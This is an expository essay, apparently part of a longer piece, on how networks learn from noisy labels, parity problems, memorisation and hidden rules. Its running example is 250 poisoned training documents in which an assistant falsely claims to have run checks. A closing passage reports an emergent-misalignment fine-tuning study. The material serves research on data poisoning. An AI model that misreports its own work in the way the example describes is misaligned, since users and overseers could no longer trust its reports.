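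In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a faster method that keeps the sums short. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) explains how the method works. The n features are divided into about ½ log n blocks, and a huge collection of examples is sorted by their values in the last block. Adding two examples with the same values in that block cancels them there. Repeating this for the other blocks leaves sums that depend on a single feature, and a majority vote over many such sums determines whether that feature is on the list. Each sum combines only about √n labels, but both the number of examples and the running time grow as 2 to a power proportional to n/log n.

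With 100 features, each sum would combine about ten labels and have a signal share, s, of about one in ten million. To limit the chance of failure to 1%, the vote on one feature would then require 9.21/s² sums, or about 9 × 10^14, although 15,000 labels are enough to determine the answer.

In some versions of the problem, more data can replace much of the computation. In noisy k-XOR, there are n hidden yes-or-no values, and each example gives a noisy parity of k randomly chosen values. A number of examples roughly proportional to n is enough to determine the values. However, *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) reports that known polynomial-time methods, whose running time grows as a fixed power of n, need about n^(k/2) examples. With 1,000 hidden values and k = 4, they need about a million.

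### What averages cannot reveal

Neural networks learn by gradient descent rather than Gaussian elimination. Gradient descent changes the weights according to an average over many examples, and the computer scientist Michael Kearns's statistical query model describes learners of this kind. In this model, the learner has no access to individual examples. It can only query the average of some quantity over the data, such as how often a feature is "yes" when the label is "odd", and the answer is accurate to within some tolerance τ.

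Because random noise only shrinks each informative average by the factor s, Kearns's model covers many methods that work on noisy data.

Statistical-query algorithms cannot learn parity efficiently, even without noise. Any two different lists of features give answers that agree on exactly half of the inputs, so a guess with 99 features right and one wrong looks no better than a random guess. The 2^100 parities are uncorrelated with one another, and the squares of their correlations with any single quantity add up to at most 1. A query with tolerance τ can therefore rule out at most about 1/τ² lists. With τ = 0.001, that is about a million lists per query, so the learner may need about 10^24 queries.

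Gradient descent overcomes this limit in special cases. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) note in *The staircase property* that general networks of polynomial size can emulate any efficient learning algorithm, which would include Gaussian elimination. Those networks have to be designed for the purpose. For ordinary networks trained on large batches, the statistical query model is a better guide to which rules are hard to learn.

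### Rules built from easier parts

Most complicated rules differ from parity in that getting part of the rule right already improves the predictions. Abbe and colleagues study an extreme case of this. Write each feature as +1 or −1, and consider the sum

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀

The last term is a parity of ten features. If it were the only term, a learner with 100 features to choose from would have to search about 17 trillion possible sets of ten, with no hint about which were nearly right. In the full sum, x₁ by itself is correlated with the answer, so a learner can find it by checking 100 features. It can then multiply x₁ by each of the remaining 99 features to find x₁x₂, and so on, for a total of at most 955 checks.

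Abbe and colleagues use the term "staircase functions" for functions with such a chain of easier parts. They prove that a network trained layer by layer can learn these functions in polynomial time, and that it does this by combining simple features into more complex ones. In their experiments, a standard image network trained by ordinary gradient descent also learned staircase functions.

A rule can be easier to learn when the training text shows its intermediate steps. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) considers models that produce their output one symbol at a time, based on the earlier symbols. Even a very simple generator of this kind can compute a noisy parity, so learning to predict its final output can be as hard as learning parity with noise. But if the text showed the running result after every feature, each step would be a simple rule about two values. A model could therefore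 learn a rule from a document that includes the reasoning, even if it would not learn that rule from thousands of answers alone.

The false claims in the running example resemble a staircase much more than a parity. An assistant that claims to have run a check uses recognisable words in a recognisable situation, and a model that learns either the words or the situation will predict the text better. A habit that appeared only when an odd number of ten unrelated features were present would be far harder to learn from the same 250 documents.

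### Whether recent work has changed the limits

No new algorithm can move the boundary for detecting a sparse signal, because Ingster's proof covers every possible test. The computational limits are less certain, because nobody has proved that parity with noise is hard for all algorithms. A better algorithm could appear at any time, and AI systems found several unexpected algorithms in 2026.

One of these concerned lattice problems, which underlie new encryption standards. They include learning with errors, a close relative of parity with noise that uses arithmetic with more than two values. Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm for some versions with extra algebraic structure. A panel of cryptographers reviewed the results and reported in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic had found no better attack for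 ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured versions, which resemble parity with noise more closely. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that using the algorithm against the encryption in use would require a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long.

OpenAI's October 2026 proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not give a faster way to learn parity with noise. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing n yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of short logical conditions, and holds that the time required grows as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, calculate that, when there are at most a few conditions per value, the proof guarantees no gain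 over trying every possibility for any input that anyone could write down. Even if parity with noise could be translated into 3-SAT without any loss, the new algorithm would be no faster than the method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, which already has a smaller exponent.

Other recent work has weakened the evidence that certain problems are hard. Researchers often predict difficulty by checking whether simple formulas called low-degree polynomials can tell data with a signal from pure noise. The low-degree conjecture said that, under certain conditions, if these polynomials fail, every efficient algorithm fails too. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) gives counterexamples. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) describes a version of noisy k-XOR that looks exponentially hard by this test, although a polynomial-time algorithm solves it.

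Both results rely on specially constructed problems, and neither gives a fast method for ordinary parity with noise. In August 2026, *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* still assumed that no polynomial-time method exists. For this problem, then, the data determine the answer but no known fast algorithm can find it. But when low-degree tests fail to detect some other signal, that is now weaker evidence that no fast algorithm can find it.

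### Where a language model differs

These results assume a learner that starts with no knowledge of the signal. In the parity problem, all 2^100 lists are equally plausible at first. A pretrained language model starts fine-tuning with some rules already far more plausible than others. If its earlier training had narrowed the possibilities to 1,000 lists, the bound on the number of labels would fall from about 15,000 to 2,400, and a computer could try every list in a fraction of a second. Similarly, a model that already represents the difference between real and invented checks doesn't have to find that direction among 10,000 others. The amount of data a model needs may therefore depend mainly on what it can already do.

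Parity is also hard only because its features are independent and evenly balanced, while features of real text are neither. If each feature in the parity problem were "yes" 90% of the time, any single feature on a list of ten would have a correlation of about 0.08 with the noiseless answer. Averaging over a few thousand examples would reveal this weak correlation, and gradient descent could start from it.

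The theory of sparse mixtures also assumes that scores are independent and that all signal items are shifted by the same amount. Copies of the same web page can make a group of ordinary documents score high together, which an auditor could mistake for a signal. But a few of the 250 documents might show the habit so plainly that the auditor would find them at once and could use them to search for the rest.

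## How gradient descent averages random errors away

Gradient descent adjusts a neural network's weights after each batch of examples, without tallying the labels to find the most common one. Random errors cancel to the extent that the adjustments they cause point in different directions.

### One training step

Suppose a batch contains 128 pictures of handwritten sevens. For each picture, the network gives each of the ten digits a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With the standard loss, a label raises its own digit's score by 1 minus that digit's probability, and lowers every other digit's score by that digit's own probability. An untrained network gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, so the label "7" raises the score for seven by 0.9 and any other label lowers it by 0.1. A random label is "7" one time in ten, so its average effect on that score is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9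 × 0.1 = 0.

If the dilution ratio α is 20, about six of the 128 labels are reliable and 122 are random. The reliable labels raise the score for seven by 5.4 units. The random labels add nothing on average, but in any one step they typically shift the score by 3.3 units up or down, so the step will probably go in the right direction. At α = 100, only one or two labels are reliable. They raise the score by 1.1 units on average, while the random labels still shift it by about 3.4, so a single step is mostly noise. Over 100 such steps, the reliable labels add 114 units and the random labels typically shift the total by only 34, as long as the network's predictions are still close to uniform.

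Averaging over many steps matters a great deal when the signal is rare. In the running example, only about one in eight batches of 512 documents would include one of the 250 consistent documents. No single batch could show the pattern, but small changes from many batches could still accumulate.

### The loss that remains after averaging

As batches grow, the sum of the pushes approaches its average. Rolnick and colleagues worked out the loss that gradient descent minimises in this limit. With m classes and α random labels for each correct one, a label is reliable with probability 1/(1 + α) and is otherwise equally likely to be any of the m classes. If p(k) is the probability that the network gives to class k, the average loss on an input is

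H_α = −[1/(1 + α)] log p(correct class) − [α/(m(1 + α))] × (the sum of log p(k) over all m classes)

The first term is smallest when the network is certain of the correct class, and the second is smallest when all classes have equal probability. Their sum is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. For ten digits and α = 100, the correct digit then has a probability of 10.9% and each wrong digit 9.9%. A network with these predictions would have very low confidence but would classify every picture correctly, because accuracy depends only on which digit ranks first.

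According to Rolnick and colleagues, more noise shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. This is exactly true for an untrained network that gives every class the same probability. Once the network favours one class, the random labels pull its probabilities back towards equality, and averaging does not remove this pull. It limits the network's confidence but does not change how it ranks the answers.

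### The experiments of 2017

So many wrong steps might have left a network unable to improve further. Rolnick and colleagues tested this on three standard image datasets, always measuring accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| Training images | Random labels per correct label (α) | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | Convolutional, 4 layers | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 categories) | 10 | Residual, 101 layers | 85% |
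| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 categories) | 5 | Residual, 18 layers | 70% (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of examples for which the correct category is among the network's five highest-ranked predictions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger networks generally lost less accuracy to noise than smaller ones.

Most of these experiments put the random labels on copies of the correctly labelled images. A network cannot fit ten contradictory labels for one image, so this design might have forced it to average them. To check, the team took 2,500 correctly labelled digits and put the random labels on other digits, using each image once. The results were essentially the same, so random labels also cancel across different images, provided the network treats those images as similar.

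That condition helps explain why, when the team diluted CIFAR-10, adding randomly labelled images from a similar dataset did less harm than adding mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, and adding static did almost no harm. In a network's last layer, the change to each weight depends on how strongly the label pushes a class score up or down, multiplied by the activity of one feature. Static probably activates different features from photographs, so its labels mostly change weights that photographs hardly use.

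### When one wrong label is too common

Errors need not be spread evenly to cancel. At α = 20, evenly spread noise leaves the correct digit with 14.3% of the labels and each wrong digit with 9.5%. Rolnick and colleagues gradually shifted the noise towards particular wrong digits, until the most common wrong label was as frequent as the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the two labels were almost equally frequent. Favouring wrong digits that networks easily confuse with the correct one made little difference.

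Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, found a similar threshold with a more extreme kind of error. They replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with the next category in the list, so all the mislabelled images from a given category got the same wrong label. With a third of the labels wrong, accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 89.2% for random errors. With half of them wrong, it was 40.7%, compared with 85.4% for random errors.

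Peng and Jin take the collapse as evidence that systematic errors do not average out. Their figures also show that such errors did little extra harm while correct labels clearly outnumbered them. When half the labels are wrong, the right and wrong categories have equal support. A network that chose between them at random would score about 47%, half its usual 94%, which is close to the observed result.

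### Checking the 1/s² law

If random labels cancel as described above, the total number of examples needed should grow as 1/s², or (1 + α)². Rolnick and colleagues reported that reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST took about 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. Including the random labels, the totals were 22,000 and 510,000. The second total is 23 times the first, and the predicted ratio is (51/11)², or 21.5.

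The law also predicts that the number of correct labels needed should grow in proportion to 1 + α, here by a factor of 4.6, and it grew by a factor of 5. Across more noise levels, the team found growth slightly faster than linear. Two rounded figures cannot establish the exact power, but they show that the number of correct labels is not all that matters. If it were, 2,000 would have been enough at both noise levels.

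Equivalently, n noisy examples are worth about s²n clean ones. This product is 182 at the first threshold and 196 at the second. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) applies the same idea to language-model pretraining, with an effective sample size of D(1 − 2η)² for D examples at noise rate η. It then approximates the factor by (1 − η)², which is much too large when the noise is heavy. At η = 0.4, the exact factor is 0.04, but the approximation gives 0.36.

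Results on ImageNet also show that the same noise rate does less harm in a larger dataset. Peng and Jin made half of the training labels wrong. With the amount of training held fixed, the accuracy of a network trained on all 1,000 categories (1.28 million images) fell from 73.8% to 71.1%. With twice as much training, it lost no accuracy. On a subset of 100 categories, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 45.9%, even though Peng and Jin allowed extra training to make up for the noise.

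### Effective batch size

The 1/s² law also applies to a single batch. If s falls by a factor of ten, the batch must be about a hundred times larger for its average gradient to point in the right direction equally often. Rolnick and colleagues describe this as a reduction in the effective batch size. They give no formula, but the law suggests that a batch of B examples has an effective size proportional to s²B.

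They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with batches of 32 to 256 examples and found that larger batches made it more resistant to noise. They then simulated an infinite batch by training on correct labels with the loss H_α. Accuracy no longer fell as α increased, which suggests that the random swings reduce accuracy and the pull towards equal probabilities does not. However, H_α uses the exact average of an endless supply of random labels, which no batch from a finite dataset can provide, so the test does not separate the benefit of larger batches from the benefit of more data.

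Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is another way to average out random errors, because the network combines more batches before its weights change much. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate fell as noise increased, and the best rate for clean data made training unstable on noisy data.

### Random words in language-model training

The same arithmetic works well for language models. Peng and Jin trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They left the input text intact but replaced some of the tokens the model had to predict with random ones. They trained the noisy models for longer so that every model received the same number of correct targets. With half of the targets random, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59 in natural-log units, an increase of 1.04 bits.

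A model that matches the frequencies in its noisy training data gives each real continuation half its former probability, so its loss should rise by exactly one bit. Nearly all of the increase therefore reflects lower confidence, and the model learned almost as much about English as it would have from clean text. In a second set of runs, random targets replaced correct ones while the amount of training stayed fixed. The rises were again close to the prediction, log₂(1 + α).

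| Random targets per correct one (α) | Predicted rise in loss (bits) | Measured rise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 |

Peng and Jin's measurements of individual gradients also suggest that random errors average out. In an untrained GPT-2, gradients from correct targets had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.001 for gradients from random targets, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. With half of the targets random, doubling the batch from four to eight examples multiplied the size of the combined gradient from correct targets by 1.9 and that from random targets by 1.45. These are close to the factors of 2 and √2 expected for aligned and unrelated gradients. The measurements cover only one layer of a model with nearly uniform predictions, where random gradients should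 cancel most completely. Much of the agreement between gradients from correct targets may also come from word frequencies, which language models learn first.

These experiments are good evidence of averaging, but under favourable conditions. Peng and Jin drew new random tokens each time, so the model had no fixed errors to memorise. Averaging also preserves only the ranking of the answers, so if the model trained on half-random targets sampled tokens from its own probabilities, about half of them would be random.

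In Peng and Jin's experiments with image generators, the share of generated images that matched the requested category fell from 94.1% to 40.6% when half of the category labels were wrong. They attribute this to how little information a category label contains, but a generator that faithfully copied its training data would match the request only about 47% of the time, which accounts for most of the drop. For an unwanted behaviour, it therefore matters whether a model always gives its top answer or samples from several.

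### Separate noise and unstable training

Random text does much less harm when it stays apart from ordinary text. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) mixed whole sequences of random tokens into GPT-2's training data. With 20% noise, the loss on clean text rose by about 1%. In Peng and Jin's runs with fixed training, a similar share of random targets (23%) raised that loss by about 10%.

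Ru and colleagues' explanation is that real text and gibberish never share the same opening words, so a model can learn to predict each separately. The gibberish barely lowers the local signal share, because the model treats it as a different kind of input. The result resembles that of adding static to CIFAR-10, and it depends little on errors cancelling.

Random tokens can also make training fail. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted them between the words of ordinary documents and ran each experiment 20 times. A run diverges when its loss rises sharply and stays high. No run diverged on clean data. For a model with 540 million weights, none diverged when 30% of the tokens were noise, but all 20 did at 70%. Deeper models diverged more easily, and one with 35 layers did so in 15% of runs with only 5% noise.

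The most harmful noise used just five different tokens, while noise from the full vocabulary of 200,000 caused fewer failures. The averaging calculations assume that training remains stable long enough for errors to cancel, but these runs did not stay stable that long. In the 540-million-weight model, Zhang and colleagues prevented every divergence with QK-layernorm, which rescales the numbers that determine how strongly each token influences the others. Peng and Jin's GPT-2 runs with α = 0.5 and α = 1 similarly failed to converge at the usual batch size, so they made the batches two and twelve times as large, respectively.

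### Wrong labels and flawed reasoning in fine-tuning

Averaging is less dependable when a pretrained model sees the same wrong labels several times. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. When 40% of the training labels were flipped at random, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 82.3%, and it fell to 75.5% when the flipped labels were chosen for their influence on the model. At that noise rate, the 10,000 training reviews should still be worth about 400 clean ones, which is probably enough for such a simple choice.

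The results also depended heavily on chance. Three runs of Llama-2, a model with seven billion weights, differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples. With 40% of the labels flipped, they reached 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. A model can therefore ignore this much noise, but having enough correct labels does not guarantee that it will. Typing and grammatical errors in the reviews had almost no effect, but this is not evidence of averaging, because the labels on those reviews were still correct.

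Reasoning data can be useful even when every final answer is wrong. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on worked solutions written by a larger model. It reached 40% accuracy on grade-school maths problems when trained on the larger model's solutions with wrong final answers, compared with 38% when trained on its solutions with right answers and 29% when trained on correct solutions written by people. Averaging away errors can't explain the 40% result if each solution counts as a single label, because all of those labels would be wrong and there would be no correct majority to find.

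But most of the steps in a solution may be sound even when its final answer is wrong. The team examined ten wrong-answer solutions from the larger model and found that six had only minor problems. They also found fundamental flaws in four of ten right-answer solutions. The style of the text mattered too. On harder, competition-level problems, having the larger model paraphrase human solutions raised accuracy from 17% to 20%.

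Chandra and colleagues then mixed in solutions that were flawed throughout. Accuracy on the competition problems was 23% with no flawed solutions, and fell to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8% as they made up 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the mix. Random errors that cancelled would have done little harm until they formed a large majority. The steady decline therefore suggests that the model was learning from the flawed solutions, although some of it may have come from losing the better solutions they replaced.

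### Noise that prevents memorisation

Averaging can explain why noise does little harm, but not why adding it sometimes helps. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) study a case where adding noise helps. Every training input combines a pattern that depends on its class with random values found in no other example. All the stored labels are correct. The theory covers cases where the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the strength of the pattern relative to that of the random values, is below roughly 1/√n for n examples.

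In this setting, ordinary gradient descent on a two-layer network provably fits the training labels by memorising the random values, and the network misclassifies at least 24% of new examples. The remedy is to flip a small, newly chosen share of the labels at every step. An example's random values help to predict only that example's label, so each flip of that label undoes some of the memorisation, and the memorisation stops growing. The network keeps learning the class pattern because every example contributes to it and most labels are correct at any step. With enough random values per example, the error on new examples becomes very small.

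In a simulation with 200 examples and a 10% chance of flipping each label, the training loss stayed around 0.5 while test accuracy steadily improved. Without flips, the training loss fell almost to zero and test accuracy remained poor.

Language models can benefit in a similar way when text is scarce and they have to train on the same text repeatedly. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares ways of corrupting tokens. Replacing 15% of them with random ones gave a lower loss on new text (3.84) than hiding 15% (3.91), and both did better than leaving the text unchanged.

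Neither result shows that a network can average out wrong labels already in its data. The flips that Huang and colleagues study change at every step, so the network never trains on the same errors for long. An ordinary labelling mistake stays the same on every pass, so a large network has repeated chances to memorise it.

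## Memorised errors and rules the output does not show

A large network can memorise every wrong label in its training data and still learn the rule behind the correct ones. Sometimes the memorised errors spoil its answers to new questions, so it seems to have learned nothing.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained standard image networks on them. The networks reproduced the random labels for at least 99% of the 50,000 training images, but their accuracy on new images was about 10%, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. The networks took longer to fit random labels than real ones, but only by a small factor.

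When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label. Accuracy on new images fell steadily as the noise increased, but it reached chance only when every label was random. The networks had therefore learned from the remaining signal while memorising the errors. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on purely random labels can help a network learn real ones afterwards, although under some conditions it does harm.

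Memorised errors still reduce accuracy. A 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way reached 87.0% accuracy with 20% label noise, 81.9% with 40% and 53.8% with 80%, according to other researchers' results quoted in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2020). Rolnick and colleagues' networks stayed accurate with heavier noise, but their training data kept every correct label and mostly gave each image contradictory labels, which a network cannot memorise.

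### How much a model can memorise

A random label with k equally likely values takes log₂ k bits to store, or about 3.3 bits for ten values. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how many bits a language model can hold by training small GPT-style models on strings of random tokens. No rule predicts such strings, so a model can improve its predictions only by memorising them. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, roughly enough for one random ten-way label. This figure is a lower bound on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average stored per weight only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

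Other estimates are lower. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) puts the capacity for facts at about 2 bits per weight, and Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per weight for random labels in very small networks built like language models. By any of these figures, the networks of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had more than enough capacity to memorise their labels. One of them had 1.65 million weights and 50,000 random labels to memorise, which amount to about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per weight.

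Suppose each document in the running example has 1,000 tokens. GPT-2's loss in Peng and Jin's experiments was about 4.1 bits per token, so a typical document would contain about 4,100 bits that the model cannot predict. At 3.6 bits per weight, GPT-2's 124 million weights could hold about 450 million bits, enough to store the 250 consistent documents more than 400 times over but only about a ninth of the million-document corpus.

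A model in this position cannot memorise everything. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text began to generalise at about the point where the data exceeded their capacity. They suggest this may be because a model without room for every example has to share information between examples. If so, a shortage of room should make a model more likely to learn the false claims as a habit, because one habit takes far less space than 250 separate documents.

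### Patterns before errors

Networks trained on images with noisy labels usually learn the general pattern first and memorise the errors later. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it fitted the rest.

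Liu and colleagues explain this order by how strongly each example changes the weights. At first, the network is about equally wrong about every image, so all the images change the weights by similar amounts. Most labels are correct, and correctly labelled images of the same class change the weights in similar directions, so the network learns the class. Once it predicts their labels confidently, the correctly labelled images have little further effect. The wrongly labelled images now have the largest effect, because the network confidently predicts something else for them. It can fit each wrong label separately by using details specific to that image.

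Liu and colleagues proved that this happens even in a linear classifier. Their proof assumes two clusters of inputs, mostly correct labels and nearly as many numbers per input as there are examples. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a two-layer image network learns in the same order. To stop the network from memorising the wrong labels, Liu and colleagues added a term to the loss that keeps it close to its own earlier predictions. With 40% noise, their network reached 89.2% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for ordinary training.

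Small language models can also learn the rule before they memorise the errors. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained one on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. For example, the training data might give 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473. After 4,000 steps, the model predicted the correct first digit for nearly all of the wrongly labelled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After 5,000 steps, it began to switch to the wrong digits, and it eventually memorised nearly all of them.

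Stopping training early is a common defence against wrong labels for this reason, but it may do little against the 250 documents. False claims in recognisable words and situations form a pattern, so a model could learn them before it starts to memorise individual errors. The documents are so rare that most batches would contain none of them, which might delay this learning.

### Why rare cases have to be memorised

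Memorising can also be the best way to predict new cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, counts an example's label as memorised if the learner predicts it after training on that example but would be unlikely to otherwise. He points out that real data contain many kinds of input that appear only once. If a collection of bird photographs has only one picture of a species, the learner cannot tell whether that species will appear again. If it ignored every such picture, it would misclassify the species that do.

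Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 kinds of input, each with a frequency proportional to one divided by its rank. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

The argument also applies to wrong labels. If a learner has seen a kind of input only once, it should keep the label it saw, as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. If it has seen many inputs of the same kind, it can detect a wrong label by comparing it with the others, and memorising that label can do harm.

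Whether a model memorises the 250 documents or learns a habit from them may therefore depend on how similar they are. If each describes a different rare laboratory test, a model could memorise 250 separate false claims and still be truthful about other checks. If they all concern software tests, a single rule would predict them all, and each document would be further evidence for that rule.

### A rule hidden behind memorised errors

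In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026), memorised errors hid a rule almost completely. The task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, where 100 + 20 = 7 because 120 is 7 more than 113. Liu and Lu trained networks on half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones.

Even when 80% of the training answers are wrong, the data contain more than enough information to identify the rule. Clock addition agrees with about 1,280 of the 6,384 training answers, while an unrelated rule would agree with about 56 by chance. Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks of different sizes for 200,000 passes through the data. Networks with enough neurons memorised all the training answers, but under the heaviest noise they did badly on new pairs. Someone who looked only at the networks' answers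 would conclude that the noise had prevented them from learning to add.

The weights told a different story, because researchers already knew an exact solution for a similar network that squares the input to each neuron. In that solution, each neuron has a frequency ω and three waves, one for each of the two numbers and one for the answer c:

cos(2πωa/113 + φ₁), cos(2πωb/113 + φ₂) and cos(2πωc/113 + φ₃), where φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃

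The neuron adds the first two waves and squares the sum. Squaring multiplies the two waves together, and the product of two cosines includes a wave that depends only on a + b. This wave lines up with the third one when c is the right answer. Each wave repeats after 113 steps, so the network doesn't need a separate rule for sums above 112. A single neuron may also give high scores to some wrong answers, but adding the scores from many neurons with different frequencies gives the right answer the highest total.

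Liu and Lu used a different kind of neuron, the standard ReLU, which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. They suspected that their networks had still learned something close to this solution. To check, they used a Fourier transform to split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies. They found the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights, kept that frequency in all three sets of the neuron's weights and deleted the rest. The filtered network had near-perfect accuracy on new pairs, even after training with 80% wrong answers. A second network, made from the deleted parts, retained much of the memorised noise but was of little use on new pairs.

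The filter forces every neuron into the form of the known solution, but it doesn't choose the phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, so it doesn't supply the rule by itself. If training had left the phases unrelated, the neurons' contributions would mostly cancel. Liu and Lu found that the phases approximately satisfied φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, though less closely as noise increased. They also replaced the ReLU with squaring after training, without changing any weights. The networks then did as well or better on new pairs and reproduced fewer of the wrong answers, so the rule depended less on the ReLU than the memorised errors did.

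The method also partly worked on a Transformer, the type of network behind language models. When Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer, accuracy on new pairs rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, and the share of wrong training answers the model reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%.

Du and colleagues found a hidden rule in their addition model without relying on frequencies. They read a prediction from each layer while the fully trained model processed sums whose wrong answers it had memorised. At the third of the model's four layers, about 50% of the predictions had the correct first digit and about 10% had the memorised one. At the last layer, almost all had the memorised digit. The model was still partly working out the right answer before replacing it with the wrong one. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports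 a related result for large classifiers, whose hidden layers are equally informative whether they were trained on noisy or clean labels.

Such rules are much harder to find without knowing what form they take. Liu and Lu also tried a general method that ranks neurons by how strongly they can affect the output and removes the weaker ones. It helped much less than filtering by frequency, which suggests the rule is spread across many neurons that also store errors. Doshi, Das and colleagues (*To grok or not to grok*, 2023) had more success removing neurons when 35% of the answers were wrong and the network squared its inputs. With very heavy noise or very few examples, their networks memorised everything and could only guess on new pairs. Poor answers alone would not show whether a network contained a hidden rule or none.

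### Why the wrong answers came first

Liu and Lu's networks began to fit the wrong answers slightly before the correct ones, the reverse of the usual order. This happened with several training methods, and the gap was larger when there was less noise.

The usual account assumes that correct labels share a pattern that is easy to find. In clock addition, knowing one of the two numbers leaves all 113 answers equally likely. Parity is hard to learn for the same reason. The correct answers therefore have no early advantage, but this doesn't explain why the wrong ones were ahead.

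Liu and Lu attribute the lead to full-batch training, in which every step uses all the examples. They argue that the combined gradient pushes harder on each wrong answer because there are fewer of them. But a small group has no such advantage if each example's gradient is independent of the others, so something else must make the wrong answers easier to fit.

The layout of the addition table may explain why the wrong answers lead and why their lead shrinks as noise increases. When a network learns the answer to one pair, it also raises the score of that answer for other pairs that share a number with it. Within a row of the table, where the first number stays the same, every correct answer is different, so learning one does not raise the score of another. A correct answer can therefore match only wrong answers in its row, while a wrong answer can match either kind. With half the table in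 the training set, a wrong answer has about 0.5 matches per row on average, whatever the noise rate. A correct answer has only 0.025 at 5% noise and 0.4 at 80%. The same holds for columns. If this explanation is right, the lead should persist with small batches, whereas Liu and Lu expect it to weaken or disappear.

Liu and Lu report the same order for handwritten digits, but their figures are not evidence of memorisation. After one pass with 5% wrong labels, the network's predictions matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones. A network would match 10.8% of the wrong labels without memorising any if it picked the true digit 2.9% of the time and otherwise chose evenly among the other nine. After the second pass, Liu and Lu's network matched 6.5% of the wrong labels and 46.3% of the correct ones.

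The size of a network can also affect whether it memorises the answers before it learns the rule. Song and Ye compared how long small networks took to learn clock division from correct answers and to memorise an equal amount of random data. According to the curve they fitted, memorising takes about 15 passes through the data when they fill 2% of a network's capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half of it. The same data fill less of a larger network's capacity, so larger networks tended to memorise the answers first, while smaller ones learned the rule straight away.

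### When behavioural tests find nothing

If a network can contain a rule that its answers don't reveal, a behavioural test that finds no sign of the rule doesn't show that the network learned nothing. One researcher looked for a similar gap between what a model learns and what its answers show, using two Llama language models with three and eight billion weights. The researcher fine-tuned them on medical advice, with bad advice making up 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples. The experiment tested whether the models would develop emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

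The researcher gave the same prompts to each model and to one trained only on good advice, then measured the cosine distance between their activations. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, and cosine distance depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. When 5% of the training advice was bad, the distance from the good-advice model was already 28% of what it was when all the advice was bad. When 10% was bad, it was 45%.

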